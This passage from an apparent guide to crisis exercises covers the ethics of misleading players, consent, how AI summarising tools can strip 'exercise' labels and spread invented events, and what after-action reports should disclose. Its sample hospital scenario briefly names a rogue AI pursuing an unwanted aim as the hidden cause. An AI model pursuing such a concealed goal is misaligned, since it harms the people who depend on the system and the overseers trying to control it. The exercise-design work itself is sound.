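An exercise with an uncertain cause has to mislead players a little. The facilitator's opening warning that fictional senders may be unreliable gives players a chance to agree to this. It is much harder to justify misleading them about the real world, for example about who will see their cards or whether a message is part of the exercise. The facilitator should not vouch for a false report, because players need one person in the room they can trust.

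Officials may reasonably worry about a record showing that they were 90% sure China was responsible, so the cards should carry code numbers instead of names. Players should also know beforehand how the organiser will use the cards. In a randomised test, organisers need only tell players that groups may receive different information and that they will learn the details later. Lamparth and colleagues obtained informed consent from their players and approval from a university ethics board. Before players leave, the control team should list every false report, especially any that mentions a real company or country.

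Fictional reports can also mislead people outside the exercise. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* recalls that in November 1979 a recorded missile-attack scenario went out by mistake beyond the headquarters of North America's air defence command. Checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, but American aircraft had already taken off. The article warns that AI tools create a new way for this to happen. One assistant summarises a fictional report and drops the exercise label, another puts the summary into a briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing as background. An official then sees three documents that agree, all based on the same invented event.

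Designers can put "exercise" in the file name and in the sentence that states the main event, because a label at the top of the page is not enough. They can then run each inject through the summarising tools players' offices use and check whether the summaries keep the label. Injects should stay off live messaging systems where possible, and the control team should collect or delete all copies afterwards.

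### What the after-action report should disclose

Readers of an after-action report can't interpret the players' decisions without knowing what the players knew when they made them. Smith and colleagues' report covers this fairly well, describing what players learned in each turn and what kinds of people took part. But it doesn't list the small changes RAND made between runs, which readers would need in order to compare the groups.

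A short statement can cover most of this. For one run of the hospital scenario, it might read:

The invitation described "a technology incident exercise" and did not mention rogue AI, and the opening briefing named no cause. All 12 players saw the four injects, at minutes 7, 27, 54 and 66. In turn one they requested a search for outside commands, and at minute 54 they learned that it had found nothing. The designers had drawn the true cause, an unwanted aim, before the exercise, but the facilitator and the expert briefer did not know it. Players learned it at minute 105, after handing in their final cards.

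The report should also include the full text of the injects, or give a release date if other groups still have to play. It should give the spread of probabilities after each inject as well as the average, the number of missing cards, and a list of the decisions with their times. If the organiser compared groups, the report should include how many there were, how the organiser assigned the briefings, and which outcome the organiser chose beforehand. It should also list any mistakes, such as an inject that arrived late or a facilitator who accidentally revealed the answer.
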